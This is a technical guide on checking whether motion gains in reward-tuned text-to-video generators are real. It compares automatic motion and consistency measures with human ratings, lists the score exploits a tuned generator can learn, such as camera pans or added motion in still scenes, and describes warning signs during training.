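Scores for appearance and identity tend to fall as motion increases. *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (Liao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the motion score in its evaluation protocol, DEVIL, has a correlation of −0.89 with VBench's subject consistency, −0.79 with background consistency and −0.64 with motion smoothness. The correlation with subject consistency comes partly from how the two scores are computed, because both use features from the same kind of image-recognition network, DINO.

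An overall average consistency score can hide an improvement. Suppose the untuned generator makes 80 calm clips with a consistency of 98 and 20 lively ones with 90, for an average of 96.4. The tuned generator makes 40 calm clips at 98.5 and 60 lively ones at 91. It scores higher in both groups, but its average drops to 94.0 because more of its clips are lively.

DEVIL groups clips into 13 intervals by amount of motion, takes the mean score in each interval, and averages those means. Empty intervals apparently count as zero, since the smoothness score of the generator GEN-2 drops from 99.4 to 57.9 with this averaging. The result mixes quality with range of motion, so an audit should compare only the intervals where both generators have clips.

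In Choi and colleagues' run, subject consistency rose from 91.78 to 98.31 along with dynamic degree, though the two don't usually rise together. The tuned generator may produce more stable subjects, or it may add pans and small shakes, which leave a subject's appearance nearly unchanged. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

#### 4. Use a judge from outside the training

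Checking a gain with a different model is not enough if that model learned from the same judgments as the reward. Ling, Zhu and colleagues (2025) include a common-sense score from a video classifier in *VMBench*, a motion benchmark. They labeled the classifier's 10,000 training clips by having VideoAlign compare them in pairs. If a generator tuned on VideoAlign learns to exploit its errors, the same exploits could therefore raise this score too.

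Vision-language models avoid that overlap but can miss brief faults. Zhan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 327 clips in which the subject lost its shape or identity, often for only a few frames. Both models came closer to the human ratings when they scored short segments and the researchers kept the lowest score. These models are also poor at identifying the cause of a fault. Only 29% of the causes that GPT-5.4 named matched the annotators' labels, and it found 19% of the labeled causes.

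When a judge rebuilds the scene or body in 3D, an apparent fault in the motion may come from the reconstruction rather than the video, as *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026) points out.

#### 5. Ask people who don't know which clip is which

*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) provides a usable design for a human preference test. Seventeen annotators compared pairs of clips covering ten kinds of motion, with five test cases for each kind, in random order and with ties allowed. A 60% preference needs about 100 independent comparisons to be two standard errors above an even split, and a 55% preference needs about 400. Repeated votes on the same pair count for less than the same number of votes on different pairs, because they aren't independent.

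The wording of the question put to human raters also matters. Zhan and colleagues used their evaluator, MotionInsight, to choose the best and worst of eight clips per prompt, then trained Wan2.1-1.3B to prefer the best. Volunteers chose the tuned model's motion over the untuned model's in 93% of forced choices, which is good evidence that it looked better. But the questions covered fidelity and overall quality, and MotionInsight's scoring instructions allow a mostly static object to score well, so the tuned model could have gained partly by producing less motion. Asking separately whether the requested action took place, as *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* does in its human study, would help to rule this out.

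#### 6. Include prompts that call for stillness

DEVIL has about 800 prompts in five grades, from static scenes to very fast action. Its controllability score is the percentage of prompt pairs from different grades in which the prompt calling for more motion produces the clip with more motion. Random ordering would give about 50%. GEN-2 scored 80.8 with a narrow range of motion, while FreeNoise-Lavie scored 58.2 with a wide one, so a generator can produce a lot of motion without matching it to the prompt.

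The controllability score depends only on how clips rank by amount of motion. If tuning added the same amount of motion to every clip, the score would not change, even though still lifes would begin to move. The audit therefore also needs to measure the amount of flow on the static prompts before and after tuning.

### Which signals reveal which exploit

The pairings below follow from how the measures work. They have not been validated together on a generator that had learned these exploits.

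| Exploit | Signal that should reveal it | Measures that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pan or zoom | Large camera part of the flow; motion in scenes that call for a fixed camera | Dynamic degree, motion smoothness |
| Camera shake | Background points with long paths and little net displacement | Average flow, subject consistency |
| Object jitter | Low straightness of the subject's tracks in short windows | Object share of the flow |
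| Texture flicker | Flow on surfaces whose tracked points stay in place | Object share of the flow |
| Deformation | Unstable distances between neighboring points; human ratings of shape | Straightness, dynamic degree |
| Implausible speed | Speed compared with real clips of the same action; human ratings | Motion smoothness, straightness |
| Short bursts of motion | Flow plotted frame by frame | Averages over the clip |
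| Motion nobody requested | More flow on prompts for still scenes | Dynamic degree on action prompts |
| Near stillness under a quality reward | Less object flow; requested actions missing | Consistency scores, VideoAlign's motion quality |

### How well the measures agree with people

*VMBench* is the most detailed attempt to match automatic motion measures to human perception. Three experts rated 1,200 clips from six generators on five aspects of motion. The table gives the rank correlations of VMBench's measures and RAFT flow with those ratings.

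| Aspect | VMBench's measure | VMBench | RAFT flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Movement per frame of points on the subject, capped at a threshold for the type of scene | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Smoothness | Share of frames without a sharp drop in image quality | 0.77 | −0.17 |
| Object integrity | Share of checks in which limb lengths and joint angles change within natural limits | 0.66 | −0.17 |
| Temporal coherence | Share of objects that don't appear or vanish without cause | 0.55 | −0.22 |
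| Common sense | Classifier trained on VideoAlign's preferences | 0.70 | −0.01 |

RAFT flow tracks the amount of motion moderately well but doesn't track its quality at all. VMBench's combined score agreed with the experts' overall preference in 70.6% of pairs, excluding ties. Removing the amplitude measure lowered agreement to 68.7%, the smallest drop from removing any of the score's five measures.

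The amplitude measure would also be easy to exploit as a reward. The formula in the supplement to *VMBench* averages the distance tracked points move between frames, so the walking and shaking figures from the earlier example get the same score. It doesn't subtract camera motion, so a person standing still in a panning shot would get credit for motion, even though Ling and colleagues describe the measure as separating the subject from the camera.

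Newer tests show lower agreement with human ratings. On Zhan and colleagues' test set of 1,386 clips, VMBench's smoothness measure had a correlation of only 0.04 with human ratings of motion continuity, compared with 0.61 for an independent person's ratings. Much of the low agreement may come from a difference in definitions, since VMBench measures blur and artifacts within frames, whereas Zhan and colleagues asked about jumps and jitter in an object's path. The newer generators may also produce fewer visible artifacts.

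For videos of people, *PhyMotion* (2026) reports that its own physics-based measure correlates with human judgments at 0.38, compared with 0.16 for VideoAlign's motion quality score. In *HumanScore* (2026), VBench's scores for appearance and subject consistency correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with the paper's measure of pose geometry, but only at 0.19 to 0.35 with its measure of how movement develops over time. A generator can therefore rank well on appearance even when the people in its videos move implausibly.

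#### Single clips and whole generators

*DynamicEval* tests the harder task of choosing the better of two individual clips when the camera moves. Babu and colleagues collected 45,000 votes on 3,000 clips from ten generators. Annotators judged whether the background and the foreground objects stayed consistent. For the background, VBench's scores matched the annotators' choices in 51% to 56% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Their own measure, combined with a VBench score, reached 58.2%, and 62.7% on pairs where all annotators agreed.

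Agreement was much better for ranking whole generators. The new measures had correlations of 0.74 for backgrounds and 0.77 for objects, compared with 0.55 and 0.33 for VBench's.

A score that is unreliable on single clips can still be useful for comparing generators, because its errors can average out over many prompts. Suppose one generator is better on every one of 100 prompts, and the score rates its clip higher 58% of the time, with independent errors. The better generator will then score higher on more than half of the prompts about 94% of the time. But this only works if the errors are random. A generator trained to raise the score, or a similar one, can cause the same scoring error on every prompt, and more clips won't cancel it out. Training also compares individual clips for the same prompt, which is where these measures are weakest.

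DEVIL's motion scores appear to agree with people much better, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 on clips from six early generators. But its raters graded how dynamic each clip was, not whether the motion was good. The scores also respond to changes in brightness and texture, so high agreement on ordinary clips doesn't make them safe as rewards.

### Warning signs during training

Some exploits show up before training ends if the developer sets aside a fixed group of prompts and measures several things at each checkpoint.

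The clearest warning that a gain isn't real is a reward that rises while scores not used in training fall, as happened in SHIFT's longer runs with fixed classifiers. Those scores should include object flow and at least one measure of quality, because consistency alone would miss motion collapse. Developers should also continue at least one run past the first good result, because a gain in motion can reverse later.

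An increase in optical flow on prompts for still scenes suggests that the generator has learned to add motion everywhere. Tracking points in a few still scenes would show whether this added motion or shimmering surfaces caused the drop in Choi and colleagues' flickering score.

Gains can also come from a few clips. If 95 of 100 clips keep an average flow of 1 pixel and five jump to 41, the mean triples to 3 while the median stays at 1. Dynamic degree can mislead through many small increases instead, because it rises sharply when many clips near the threshold gain a little motion. Plotting each clip's flow before and after tuning reveals both patterns and shows which clips changed most, so that those can be watched first.
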